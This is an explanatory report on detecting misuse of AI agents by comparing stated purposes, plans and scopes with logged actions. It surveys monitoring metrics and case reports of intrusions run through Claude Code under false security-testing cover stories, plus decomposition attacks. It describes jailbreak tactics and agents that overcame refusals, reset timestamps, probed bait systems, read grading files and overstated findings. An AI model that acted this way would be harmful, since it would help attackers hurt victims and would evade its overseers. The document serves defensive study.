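# Comparing an AI agent's declared plan with its observed actions to detect misuse

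## What is declared, what is observed and what counts as misuse

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an e-mail account. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent acts by itself, and some of its actions are hard to reverse. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible.

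Someone who misuses an agent often describes the work as innocent. A user can call a break-in an authorised security test, or split it into tasks that each look harmless (a decomposition attack). One way to detect this is to compare what someone declared about the work with what the agent did. How much the comparison can reveal depends on who made the declaration and how complete the record of actions is.

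### The agent loop and the trace

In an invented run, a user tells an agent that a client has hired her to test its web shop, and asks for a list of known flaws on the client's test server. The operator, the company that provides the agent and sets its limits, allows the run to access only that server. The agent writes down three steps: find out which software versions the server runs, look up their known flaws, and write a report.

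The model then works in a loop. It first produces a command that scans the server. An ordinary program around the model executes the command and appends the output to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and produces the next command. In the fourth round, the output includes a file containing a database password. The agent uses the password to log in to a second machine, copies 200 customer records "to demonstrate impact", and writes its report.

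The trace is the ordered record of all this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a message as a triple (s, r, c) of sender, receiver and content, and the trace up to turn t as the sequence of messages m₁, …, mₜ. The sender may be the user, the agent, a tool or an outside party. A monitor is a second system that reads all or part of a trace and scores or flags it.

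The invented trace doesn't show whether the run is misuse. Scanning a server is dual-use, since attackers and legitimate testers both do it. If a client hired the user, the scan is a paid service and the login to the second machine is an overstep, perhaps a well-meant one. If there is no client, the whole run is a break-in, including the steps that matched the declared plan.

### Four forms of declaration

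A "declared plan" is any statement of what an agent will do and why. The invented run contains four such statements, and they deserve very different amounts of trust.

The user supplies the stated purpose, which here is that a client has hired her to test its shop. If the run is misuse, she has a reason to lie about the purpose, and doing so takes only one sentence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who lied in this way by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Honest users also pose a problem, though a smaller one, because they tend to be vague about what they want.

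The agent's plan is the list of steps it writes before or while it acts. If the agent believes the user, it has no motive to falsify the plan, but usually nothing forces it to follow the plan either. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents whose developers had put a plan into their instructions. It describes such plans as only advisory, because at each step the model works from everything in the conversation, including error messages and file contents as well as the plan. Agents also often depart from plans they wrote themselves. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this by passing a model's own plan to a generic agent loop. The agents carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. The tasks were harmless, such as fixing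 software and navigating websites.

Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text that a model produces on the way to an action. Research is mixed on how reliably it shows intent, although it looks like the best evidence available. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) sums up experiments in which models based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and others in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes a mismatch between stated reasoning and actual computation from a mismatch between stated and actual behaviour. One can occur without the other. In the social simulations of *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents carried out the decisions they had stated, but those decisions did not follow from their written reasoning.

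This evidence may also be getting weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what the model can do when told to than of what it does in ordinary use.

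The declared scope lists the targets, data and operations that a run must stay within. In the invented run, the operator set the scope, and an operator rarely has a reason to lie about its own limits. But an attacker who runs the agent on a private machine with a private configuration also writes the scope, and may have a reason to lie about it.

A scope is also easier to check than a plan. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes obligations, things a run should do, from prohibitions, things it must never do. A scope consists of prohibitions, so a single connection to the wrong machine shows a breach as it happens. A plan consists mostly of obligations, so an observer can't confirm that the agent skipped a step until the run is over, and there may have been several acceptable ways to do the job.

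### Where the record of actions comes from

The easiest records to obtain are the agent's messages to the user and, where the provider shows it, its reasoning. In these records the agent describes its own actions, and it may leave some out. In the invented run, for example, its final report might describe the flaws on the test server but not mention the database. Bühler and colleagues add that some providers encrypt the reasoning they return, so an outside monitor sees the actions without any explanation of them.

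Tool calls are better evidence, since the program around the model logs them as it executes them, but one call can include many operations. In an honest run that Bühler and colleagues recorded, an agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. One piece of code, logged as a single action in the trace, contacted the reference database Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles. They also built a hostile version of the task, in which an added instruction told the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploaded the user's private login keys to an outside server and then ran the check the task called for, but the trace showed one command that finished without an error.

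A recorder at the operating system and network level shows what that command did. It logs the programs that start, the files they open and the hosts they contact, whether the agent acted directly or through a script. In the hostile example, the log showed a program opening the private key file and then a connection to a server not on the task's list of allowed hosts.

A low-level log doesn't record the purpose of an agent's actions. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this the semantic gap in *AgentSight*. An agent writing a data-analysis script produces the same kind of file events as an agent writing a malicious one. *AgenticOS* (2026) makes the same point about system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. They are neutral in isolation, and what matters is whether their effect fits the declared task. Activity on remote services is also hard to observe, because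 a connection to a mail provider looks much the same from outside whether the message is an invoice or a fraud.

Zheng and colleagues tried to join the two views with a system that intercepts the text passing between the agent and its model and records events in the operating system. It links the two streams by which process started which, by timing (an action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response), and by matching names, such as a file name that appears in both. A second language model then reads the joined record. In their test, a user asked an agent to build a program, and the project's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The system reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the actions were inconsistent with the stated goal. The recording added about 3% to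 running times. The test shows that the method can work but not how often it does, because it covered a single attack staged by the researchers and included no count of false alarms.

### Four causes of a mismatch

When a monitor finds that an agent's actions depart from its declared plan, misuse is one of several possible explanations. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. They distinguish it from misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and from mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will cause harm. They also warn that these areas overlap and do not cover everything.

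In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. Pramod and colleagues count this as misuse, which is reasonable, since the third party is misusing the agent. But when comparing declarations with actions, it is better to treat injections separately, because the user's stated purpose is true, which makes an injection much easier to spot than a lying user.

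An agent can misbehave without any attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two distinct routes to harm. It describes a test that gave models very hard hacking exercises and left surrounding systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's product safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Smaller cases can look almost innocent. Bühler and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure about an agent that already had the right data but uploaded it to a public website without permission, just to get a link that its browser tool could cite.

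Most departures are probably more ordinary than this. Agents make errors, and they also change their plans for good reasons. Liu and colleagues found that some coding agents overrode the given plan depending on how hard the problem was. Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which every run had passed its tests, and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them. The agent had used an irrelevant network service in eight and read the files that graded its work in six. Reading those files is closer to cheating than to error, though the line between the two can be blurred.

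For each form of declaration and each cause, the table gives a judgement on whether comparing the declaration with the agent's actions could reveal that cause.

| Declaration | Misuse by the user | Prompt injection | Misbehaviour of the agent | Error or sensible replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Only if some action goes beyond what the false purpose would need | Usually, as the injected action has no place in the user's task | Often, unless the action also helps the task | Some errors; replanning towards the same goal shows no mismatch |
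| Agent's plan | Rarely, as a deceived agent can keep to its plan | Yes if the injection comes after the plan, no if it shaped the plan | Only if the plan leaves the action out | Yes, which makes it a large source of false alarms |
| Stated reasoning | Rarely, as the reasoning repeats the false purpose | Sometimes, if the reasoning mentions the new instruction | Sometimes, but a model can leave the motive out | Often, and it may explain the change |
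| Declared scope | Yes if the operator set it and the target lies outside; no if the attacker wrote it | Yes if the action leaves the scope | Yes if the action leaves the scope | Yes if the action leaves the scope, but it looks like a deliberate breach |

Misuse under a false purpose is the hardest case here. If the invented run had no database login and no client had ever hired the user, the agent would still scan the server, look up the flaws and write the report. Its reasoning would be sincere and its actions would match its plan, so a monitor that compares plan with action would find nothing wrong. The user's claim about the client would be false, but the trace might contain neither a contract nor the name of the server's owner. A monitor can still check whether the actions make sense for the stated purpose (a security test seldom needs 200 customer records), or somebody can check the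 claim against outside facts. Making the agent follow its plan more closely does not help with either check.

### Recall, false-positive rate and AUC

Three numbers describe how well a monitor performs. Suppose a monitor gives each trace a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Four harmful traces score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless traces score 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The operator flags every trace that scores 6 or more.

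Recall is the share of harmful traces that the monitor flags, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traces that it flags, here 1 of 5, or 0.20. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 0.50. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmful trace scores higher in 17 of the example's 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Pramod and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.52 for one monitor on prompt injections and compared it to a coin flip.

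The rules that Bühler and colleagues wrote for operating-system events caught 14 of the 18 planted attacks that an agent carried out in 50 runs, a recall of 0.78. In all four misses, a script added a malicious address to a project's settings, inside the folder that the agent was free to edit. The other 32 runs raised no alert, so the measured false-positive rate was zero, but with so few runs a true rate as high as 9% would still be compatible with this result at 95% confidence.

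Small differences in that rate matter a great deal because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, misuse is rare in the real world but common in benchmarks. Their tests allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%. If 20 of 100,000 runs in a day were misuse, a monitor with a recall of 0.95 and a 10% false-positive rate would flag 19 of them along with 9,998 harmless runs, so a reviewer would find one real case in roughly 530 flags. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who rely on it. False positives also affect users. OpenAI told them to expect that its safeguards for Astra would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

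## Case reports of intrusions carried out under a false purpose

Real attackers, like the user in the invented run, have told agents that somebody ordered or permitted a security test. Anthropic and several security firms have described three such intrusions in enough detail to compare that story with what the agent did. All three attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer. Anthropic thinks attackers probably use other companies' models in similar ways, but it can only observe its own.

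### GTG-1002: espionage described as defensive testing

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected that the group was using Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

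The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to starting the campaign, because Claude is trained to avoid harmful work.

Besides lying about its purpose, the group split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws, checking whether a password worked or extracting data from a database. It did this with a framework, a program that ran between the operators and Claude and connected the model to scanners, a browser and machines for running commands. The framework gave each job to a separate instance of Claude, called a sub-agent. According to Anthropic, each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The framework tracked the attack as a whole, decided when to start the next phase and collected the results from many sessions.

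Anthropic describes Claude as the orchestrator that split the attacks into jobs, but also writes that Claude did the jobs without access to the wider malicious context. It is unclear how these descriptions fit together. This matters for detection because, if one instance of Claude did the splitting, its trace would have contained far more of the attack than any sub-agent's trace.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

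1. **Choosing a target.** A human operator entered a target and the framework set Claude to work on it. The operators told their cover story at this point.
2. **Reconnaissance.** Claude catalogued the target's systems, login mechanisms and possible weaknesses, and did so for several targets at once. In one of the successful intrusions it mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, such as databases.
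3. **Finding and testing flaws.** Claude wrote attack code for the flaws it had found, tested whether the code worked and reported to the operator.
4. **Collecting credentials.** Claude gathered passwords and certificates from internal services, tried them on other systems and worked out which ones opened what.
5. **Collecting data.** Claude searched databases, extracted their contents and sorted them by their value as intelligence.
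6. **Documentation.** Throughout the campaign Claude kept files on the services, credentials and data it had found, so that another operator could take over. Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams.

Humans approved the move from reconnaissance to active attack, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of which data to take and keep. Anthropic gives times for two examples. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second, a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude had already downloaded the data to the attackers' system by the time the operator reviewed the results.

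Much of what Claude did was dual-use, and the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate testers also use. The actions that most clearly contradicted the stated purpose came after the break-in. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account for later access and ranked the copied data by intelligence value. A tester might copy a few records or even create an account as proof of access, but has no use for an intelligence ranking. The choice of targets was also hard to reconcile with the cover story, because a security firm would need permission from each of some 30 organisations, including government agencies in several countries. A sub-agent checking a single password had no way to detect this mismatch.

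Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack and doesn't identify any single action or false statement that gave the group away. The volume and persistence of the activity therefore probably did more to expose the group than any comparison between its stated purpose and its actions. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the cover story worked. Over the ten days after the detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse (programs that flag suspicious activity) and began to prototype earlier detection of autonomous attacks.

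Claude also frequently overstated its findings to the attackers. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it told them. Investigators also have to check its claims, and the victim's own records are the best way to confirm whether a break-in happened.

### Objections to the GTG-1002 report

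Anthropic inferred from the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. At the peak, Claude performed several operations per second, too fast for a person to give each command. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material itself rather than explaining it to a human reader.

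The pace of the operations is good evidence that nobody directed each command, but it only weakly supports a figure as specific as 80 to 90 percent. Anthropic doesn't say what unit it used to measure the work. The operator accounts for at most a seventh of the time in its two worked examples, which roughly fits the estimate, but these are illustrations and not a count. A conventional script can also perform several operations per second, so the pace can't distinguish decisions the model made from steps the attackers had programmed into the framework.

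Security researchers objected to the claim soon after the report appeared. In a BleepingComputer article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that readers still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often humans had to intervene or how reliable the outputs were. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes her and includes a reply from Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team.

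Klein acknowledged that humans had built the framework, which he called the hardest part of the entire system. A human also reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude went on to the next step. CyberScoop counted at least four points in the attack chain at which a human checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work. Klein described the operation as "not fully automatic", although he estimated that without Claude it would have taken a team of about ten people. His description is compatible with the figure of 80 to 90 percent if that figure covers only running the attacks and not building the framework. But a reader who saw only the percentage would probably greatly underestimate the human work involved.

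The other main complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical details, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has reached them. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report therefore contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products already detect the techniques it describes. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

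Indicators would help confirm that the break-ins happened, but they would not show what the operators told Claude or how they worded the jobs. Easterly's request for prompts, code samples and failures is more relevant here, because without the prompts nobody outside Anthropic can check whether each job looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic's claim that each one did is plausible, and later sections describe experiments that test the same idea, but in this case the only support for it is Anthropic's own account.

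According to a commentary in SC Media, the success rate was about 10 to 17 percent if a "handful" means three to five of the 30 targets. This could mean either that the targets defended themselves well or that the method had serious limits. Also according to the commentary, no government agency had publicly confirmed the link to China. Klein based that link on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and on the choice of targets, and to a lesser extent on clues such as activity during office hours and a pause on a Chinese holiday.

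Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a state-sponsored group would choose a major American model, whose provider was likely to notice, when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted people to see the attack. This is speculation, but if she is right, GTG-1002 is a poor guide to attackers who are trying to hide.

### The Mexican government intrusions

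In the second case, the agent recognised that the stated purpose didn't fit the instructions, but the intrusion went ahead. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that sells security products, first described the case in late February 2026 and followed with a technical report in April. It found that an unknown attacker had used Claude Code and OpenAI's models to break into Mexican government bodies and copy tax, civil and voter records.

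Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, describes an attacker who told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a reward that an organisation pays to outsiders who find flaws in its systems. The attacker asked for a penetration test (an authorised attack meant to find flaws) of the federal tax authority, and added rules that included deleting logs and command history. Claude called these instructions red flags. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions," it wrote, and added that a real participant has to document them for the report.

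Before any break-in, Claude compared the stated purpose with a requested action and found that they conflicted, but the attacker later overcame its refusals. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security vendor's summary of Gambit's April report, says that only about 40 minutes passed between Claude's first refusal and the first attack code running on a live government server. An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that Claude still refused some demands during the campaign. An objection to deleting logs, followed within the hour by an attack on the same target, would probably have been a strong signal of misuse, but a monitor would have had to read the whole exchange, not just the latest command, to catch it.

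According to SOCRadar's timeline, the attacker prepared the project in November 2025 and began operations in late December with the tax authority. Claude scanned the authority's public systems and refined the attack code, at one stage editing a script eight times in seven minutes. Once inside, it changed a scheduled script to gain full control of a machine and reset the file's timestamps to make the change harder to notice. The attacker then ran a program that collected data from 305 of the authority's internal servers and passed it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, which produced 2,597 reports on the servers. With stolen credentials, the attacker moved through further systems and other government bodies. Late in the campaign, the attacker built a service that drew live taxpayer data from the authority's systems and another that used such data to forge official tax certificates.

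Most of the early steps could belong to a real bug bounty, since participants also have to scan systems and show that a flaw can be exploited. Resetting the timestamps didn't fit that purpose, for the reason Claude had given about logs. The live data service and the forged certificates were even further from it, because neither helps to find or report a flaw. In the state of Jalisco, according to SOCRadar, the attacker also installed rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence) across 20 agencies. A monitor could have recognized that these actions fell outside a bug bounty without knowing whether one existed.

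Gambit's figures for the agent's share of the work are better supported than Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002, because Gambit recovered records of the sessions. The attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, from which Claude executed 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so a human was directing Claude fairly closely. Claude generated about 75 percent of the commands that ran on remote machines. This is a narrower measure than the 80 to 90 percent estimated for GTG-1002, because it counts only commands rather than all "tactical work".

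Gambit asked Dragos, a security firm that specialises in industrial systems, to analyse one part of the case, the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts that the AI models had written. In January 2026, after breaking into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial equipment, judged the server to be a valuable target and studied the manufacturer's documentation. It then compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the industrial systems.

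Dragos concluded that the attacker had not previously aimed to reach industrial equipment and that Claude had identified the target independently. Misuse by the user and misbehaviour by the agent are hard to separate here, because the user gave the agent a harmful task and the agent extended it to a more dangerous target that the user had not chosen. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network, with "APEX PREDATOR" in its name. That is an unusual name for a security testing tool, though it does not prove that the stated purpose was false.

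Researchers at Gambit, an outside firm, were trying new ways to observe hackers online when they found publicly accessible evidence of several attacks, including long conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Dragos says the material was recovered in late February, about two months after the first break-in. The agent had raised an objection in the meantime, but Gambit's discovery is the only means of detection these reports describe.

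### Disputed points in the Mexican case

Gambit's February and April accounts differ on the dates and the victims. In February it described about a month of activity starting in December and 150 gigabytes of stolen data. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) lists the victims at that stage as ten government agencies and a financial institution. In April Gambit described activity from late December to mid-February and listed nine government organisations as victims, with no financial institution. A longer investigation could explain the later end date, and perhaps the shorter list of victims if Gambit could not confirm some of them.

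The number of attackers is uncertain. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* and SOCRadar both describe one person, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. A summary in SC Media credits Claude with identifying the 20 security flaws that the attacker used. But according to SOCRadar, the attacker had 20 exploits for 20 flaws listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so Claude did not discover them.

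OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to use them in ways that break its policies, but Gambit says ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to move through networks and which credentials to use. Dragos also found that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data. OpenAI's and Gambit's accounts could both be true if the models refused openly hostile requests but analysed server data that looked like ordinary administration, though this is a guess.

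In the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026), several of the supposed victims deny that they were breached. The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The national electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months, and the government of Jalisco said that only federal networks had been affected. Monterrey's water utility said it had detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025.

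These denials carry different weight. The utility's statement doesn't contradict Dragos, because Dragos dates that break-in to January 2026. The tax authority's statement does contradict Gambit, but clean access logs are weak evidence that no break-in happened, because the attacker asked for logs to be deleted. But Gambit worked from material the attacker had left behind, much of which AI models had written, and in the GTG-1002 case Claude claimed successes it did not have. Gambit's counts of stolen records would be more convincing if a victim had confirmed them. Dragos supports Gambit's account of the water utility intrusion, but it worked at Gambit's invitation and covered only that intrusion.

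Gambit also had a commercial reason to want attention. It published its first findings alongside the announcement that it was coming out of "stealth" (working without publicity) with $61 million in funding. But Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts in response to the findings, so it is much better established that the misuse happened than how large it was.

### GTG-2002: extortion under a support contract

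Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an earlier, simpler case, in which a criminal tracked as GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and extort the data's owners. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The attacker put the false purpose in a configuration file that Claude Code reads as standing instructions, claiming that the work was network security testing under official support contracts. The same file contained detailed attack methods and rules for choosing which victims to attack first, so it also held much of the evidence against the cover story. Anthropic shows a sample file but labels it as simulated, so its wording is not evidence of what the attacker wrote.

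Claude first scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak systems. It then helped break into networks and collect credentials, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools so that security software would not detect them. After copying personal, medical and financial data, it analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Finally, it wrote ransom notes, most of them for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. A security test would not include ransom notes, and it would include disguised malicious programs only if the client had specifically agreed to them.

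Anthropic later presented this case as an earlier stage of AI misuse, in which humans still directed the operations. It seems to differ from GTG-1002 only in degree. According to the August report, Claude already made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take. The main changes in GTG-1002 were that the attackers built a framework to run many such operations at once and limited their own part to approvals.

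Anthropic dates its findings to June 2025 but doesn't explain how it noticed the attacker. It banned the accounts and began developing two new detection methods, one of them a classifier for this kind of activity. That work suggests its existing detection was not well suited to the case, even though the contradiction was plain.

The table compares the three cases on the four points that matter for detection.

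| Case | What the attacker declared | What the agent did, in order | Which actions contradicted the declaration | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Defensive testing by employees of security firms | Mapped systems, tested flaws, broke in, collected credentials, copied and ranked data, documented the attack | Creating a hidden account and ranking data by intelligence value; attacking about 30 unrelated organisations | Anthropic, in mid-September 2025, through the sustained activity; start date not published |
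| Mexican government | A bug bounty | Objected to deleting logs, then scanned, broke in, took control of machines, helped to move through networks and copy data | Resetting timestamps; the attacker's live data service and forged certificates | Claude objected before the first break-in; Gambit found the conversations about two months later |
| GTG-2002 | Security testing under support contracts | Scanned for weak systems, broke in, disguised malicious programs, copied data, set ransom amounts, wrote ransom notes | Disguising programs without a client's agreement; setting ransoms and threatening victims | Anthropic, by June 2025; method of detection not published |

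### Limits of case reports

These three case reports are strong evidence that attackers can get agents to do real harm under a false purpose, and they identify actions that a monitor could look for. They can't show how common such attacks are or how well any monitor would catch them.

These case reports cover only attackers who were caught. GTG-1002 was conspicuous because of its volume, and the Mexican attacker left conversations where strangers could find them. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found similar carelessness in two other Latin American campaigns, where one group left a chat interface for AI models open to the internet and another left hundreds of attack scripts in a public folder. Unit 42 considers such lapses the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers who use AI. An attacker who worked slowly, chose few targets and secured the server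 would be much less likely to appear in any report. The same limitation applies to newer cases, such as the intrusions from Anthropic's September 2026 report that The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) covers.

Nobody can calculate recall from case reports, since that would require knowing how many harmful runs went unnoticed. The reports don't provide a false-positive rate either. Resetting a timestamp looks damning in the Mexican case, but an honest tester may also do it if the client wants to know whether its staff would notice a stealthy intruder. To judge how useful the signal is, someone would have to count how often it occurs in legitimate work. Investigators who already know that a run was an attack will also see its contradictions more easily than a monitor would at the time.

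Each investigator also sees only part of an attack. Anthropic sees what users send to Claude and what Claude returns, but not what the attackers do with other tools. Gambit saw what one attacker had left exposed. Investigators who have only the victim's machines may not be sure that an agent was involved. In one of the two campaigns it investigated, Unit 42 inferred the use of AI partly from numbered scripts and repeated corrections, which a human programmer can also leave behind. Without the conversation, investigators also have no stated purpose to compare with the actions.

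The organisations that publish these reports usually have something to gain from them. Anthropic admits in its reports that attackers misused its product, which is embarrassing, but they also advertise what the product can do and how well the company investigates. Dragos and SOCRadar both end their reports with advice that favours the kind of products they sell. To its credit, Dragos tempers the more dramatic version of its story by writing that current AI models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

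A case report can't separate causes that occurred together. The GTG-1002 operators lied about their purpose and also split the work into harmless-looking jobs. Claude might have done the jobs without the lie, or believed the lie without the splitting, so the case doesn't show which tactic made the attack possible.

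## Why harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack

In theory, an attacker can hide an attack by splitting it into separate requests, without lying about their purpose, because each request can be one that honest users also make. A monitor then has to evaluate the whole sequence, and how much evidence the sequence provides depends on which innocent explanation the monitor has to rule out.

### The formal definition

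Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as a sequence of requests q₁, …, qₖ from a user with a harmful goal h, where

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The symbol ⊨ means roughly "is enough to achieve". Together the requests are enough to achieve the goal, but no single request is. The definition still holds if the user mixes in unrelated harmless requests.

In one trace from their benchmark, a user asks an agent to look up a company's employee portal, draft a notice to staff in the style of the IT department, open an e-mail account, send the notice to employees, save the replies in a table and log in to the portal. Office workers make requests like the first three every day. Together, the six requests form a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. The example doesn't fully fit the definition, because collecting other people's passwords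 and logging in with them looks suspicious even without the earlier requests. Real attacks probably also include some steps that look more suspicious than others.

If an attacker and an honest user send the same words, a filter that judges each request separately, by its words alone, has to block both or allow both. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a more accurate filter doesn't solve this, because the request doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two users. Pramod and colleagues express the same idea in probabilities. The probability of the harmful goal is close to 0 given only the latest message, but approaches 1 given the earlier trace too.

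An agent's own refusal training has the same weakness if the agent can't see the earlier requests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for decomposition attacks, recreates this situation by giving agents one subtask at a time and clearing the conversation after each one.

The same logic applies to combinations of agents and tools. Suppose a forbidden result needs two abilities, and two agents have one each. Each agent passes a safety check, but together they can reach the result. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* and concedes that the mathematics is old, since security researchers have studied attackers who combine permissions for decades. (Spera works for a company and has filed a patent application on the paper's methods.) *Runaway Reaction* (2026) adds that although safe skills can form an unsafe combination, every skill in a safe combination is safe, because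 the combination can do everything its parts can.

A list of approved agents can't always block dangerous combinations without also blocking safe ones. In a proof from *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), agent A₁ is dangerous only together with B₁, and A₂ only together with B₂. The pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ are safe, so a list that permits all safe pairs has to include all four agents, which means it also permits the dangerous pair A₁ with B₁.

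Ordinary work often combines the results of several steps, so a monitor can't treat combination on its own as a warning sign. It has to recognise what the steps do together. Spera examined 900 multi-tool runs from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once.

### Permitted outputs and safe models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument for language models in *LLM Censorship*. They called the attack a "mosaic prompt" and noted a similar idea in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots each perform an innocent-looking action and together poison a human. Their own example is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. In three separate conversations, a user asks for an e-mail inviting the recipient to download a file, a function that records keystrokes and a function that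 sends a file to a remote server. The user then combines the answers.

In the paper's notation, a forbidden text w equals S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. The argument depends on the provider permitting every piece, which is doubtful for the keystroke function today. It also depends on the filter being unable to see the other conversations, so it doesn't show that a monitor reading all of a user's requests together would fail.

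The strongest assumption is that the user already knows S and what to ask for. In an extreme example from Glukhov and colleagues, a model that outputs single letters technically provides the pieces of any forbidden text, but a user who knows how to arrange them must already know the text. Splitting therefore helps an attacker only if the pieces contain something the attacker lacks.

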